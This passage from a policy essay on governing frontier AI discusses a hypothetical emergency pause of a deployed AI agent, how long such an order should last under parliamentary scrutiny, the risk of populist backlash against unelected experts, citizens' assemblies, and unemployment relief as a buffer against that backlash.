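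The benefits ministry, which uses the agent to process claims, switches to a second supplier that it last tested in May. Some payments arrive two days late. On 12 August the developer goes to court, where a judge upholds the pause but lets customers use a version that can't connect to other computers. The developer's first fix fails, so on 21 August the institute renews the order until 4 September, which gives parliament three days after its return to debate it.

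The plan could still fail in several ways. A minister with the power to dismiss the head of the institute could do so on 8 August. The order would not affect copies of the model that people had already downloaded. A parliament busy with the riots might let the pause lapse by not voting in time. The law could instead keep the pause in force until parliament voted to end it, but then an official could keep a product off the market indefinitely while legislators were distracted.

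Under Britain's general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can issue emergency rules while Parliament is away, but Parliament has to meet within five days, and the rules lapse a week after ministers present them unless both Houses approve. Ministers chose not to use these powers for COVID-19, so the pandemic did not show how well the powers work.

### Would protecting experts make people resent them?

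The main objection to all these protections is that they could provoke the hostility they are meant to withstand. In the August example, an unelected official takes away a service that people use while their representatives are on holiday, and a populist could exploit that with little exaggeration. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants much stronger AI oversight, but it also insists that a government accountable to Parliament must ultimately decide which risks society should accept.

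One partial safeguard is to protect experts' measurements while leaving politicians to decide how much risk is acceptable. In the example, parliament set the threshold and the institute only established that the model had crossed it. This works best if parliament has time to scrutinise the law. Smith complained that the British government introduced its October amendment so late that legislators would probably have only one real chance to do so. An emergency bill written during riots would get even less scrutiny, which is a good reason to pass such laws in calmer times.

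Governments could also involve the public directly. Gandhi and colleagues think their framework would be legitimate only if affected communities helped to choose which risks it covers, and a citizens' assembly could similarly help to set danger thresholds. After the yellow vest protests in France, 150 randomly chosen people spent months writing climate proposals, which President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on "without filter". He then rejected or weakened many of them, and in early 2021 the members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average. Public deliberation may therefore do more harm than good if a government isn't prepared to accept the result.

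Oversight bodies might also need less protection if fewer people were desperate. Fetzer found that benefit cuts raised support for UKIP, which suggests that relief for displaced workers could protect these bodies by making it harder for a government hostile to them to win power. Relief may not be enough, since benefits don't restore lost status, and it takes money and officials' time that could go to oversight.

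Writing unemployment relief into law before a crisis would leave lawyers and legislators freer to deal with frontier AI during one. Since 1970 the United States has had a programme that automatically extends unemployment benefits in states where unemployment rises sharply. It took effect across most of the country in 2020, but Congress still had to create much larger programmes within weeks, and old computer systems in many states delayed payments. A government that expects AI to cause mass layoffs could set the benefits and test the payment systems now.
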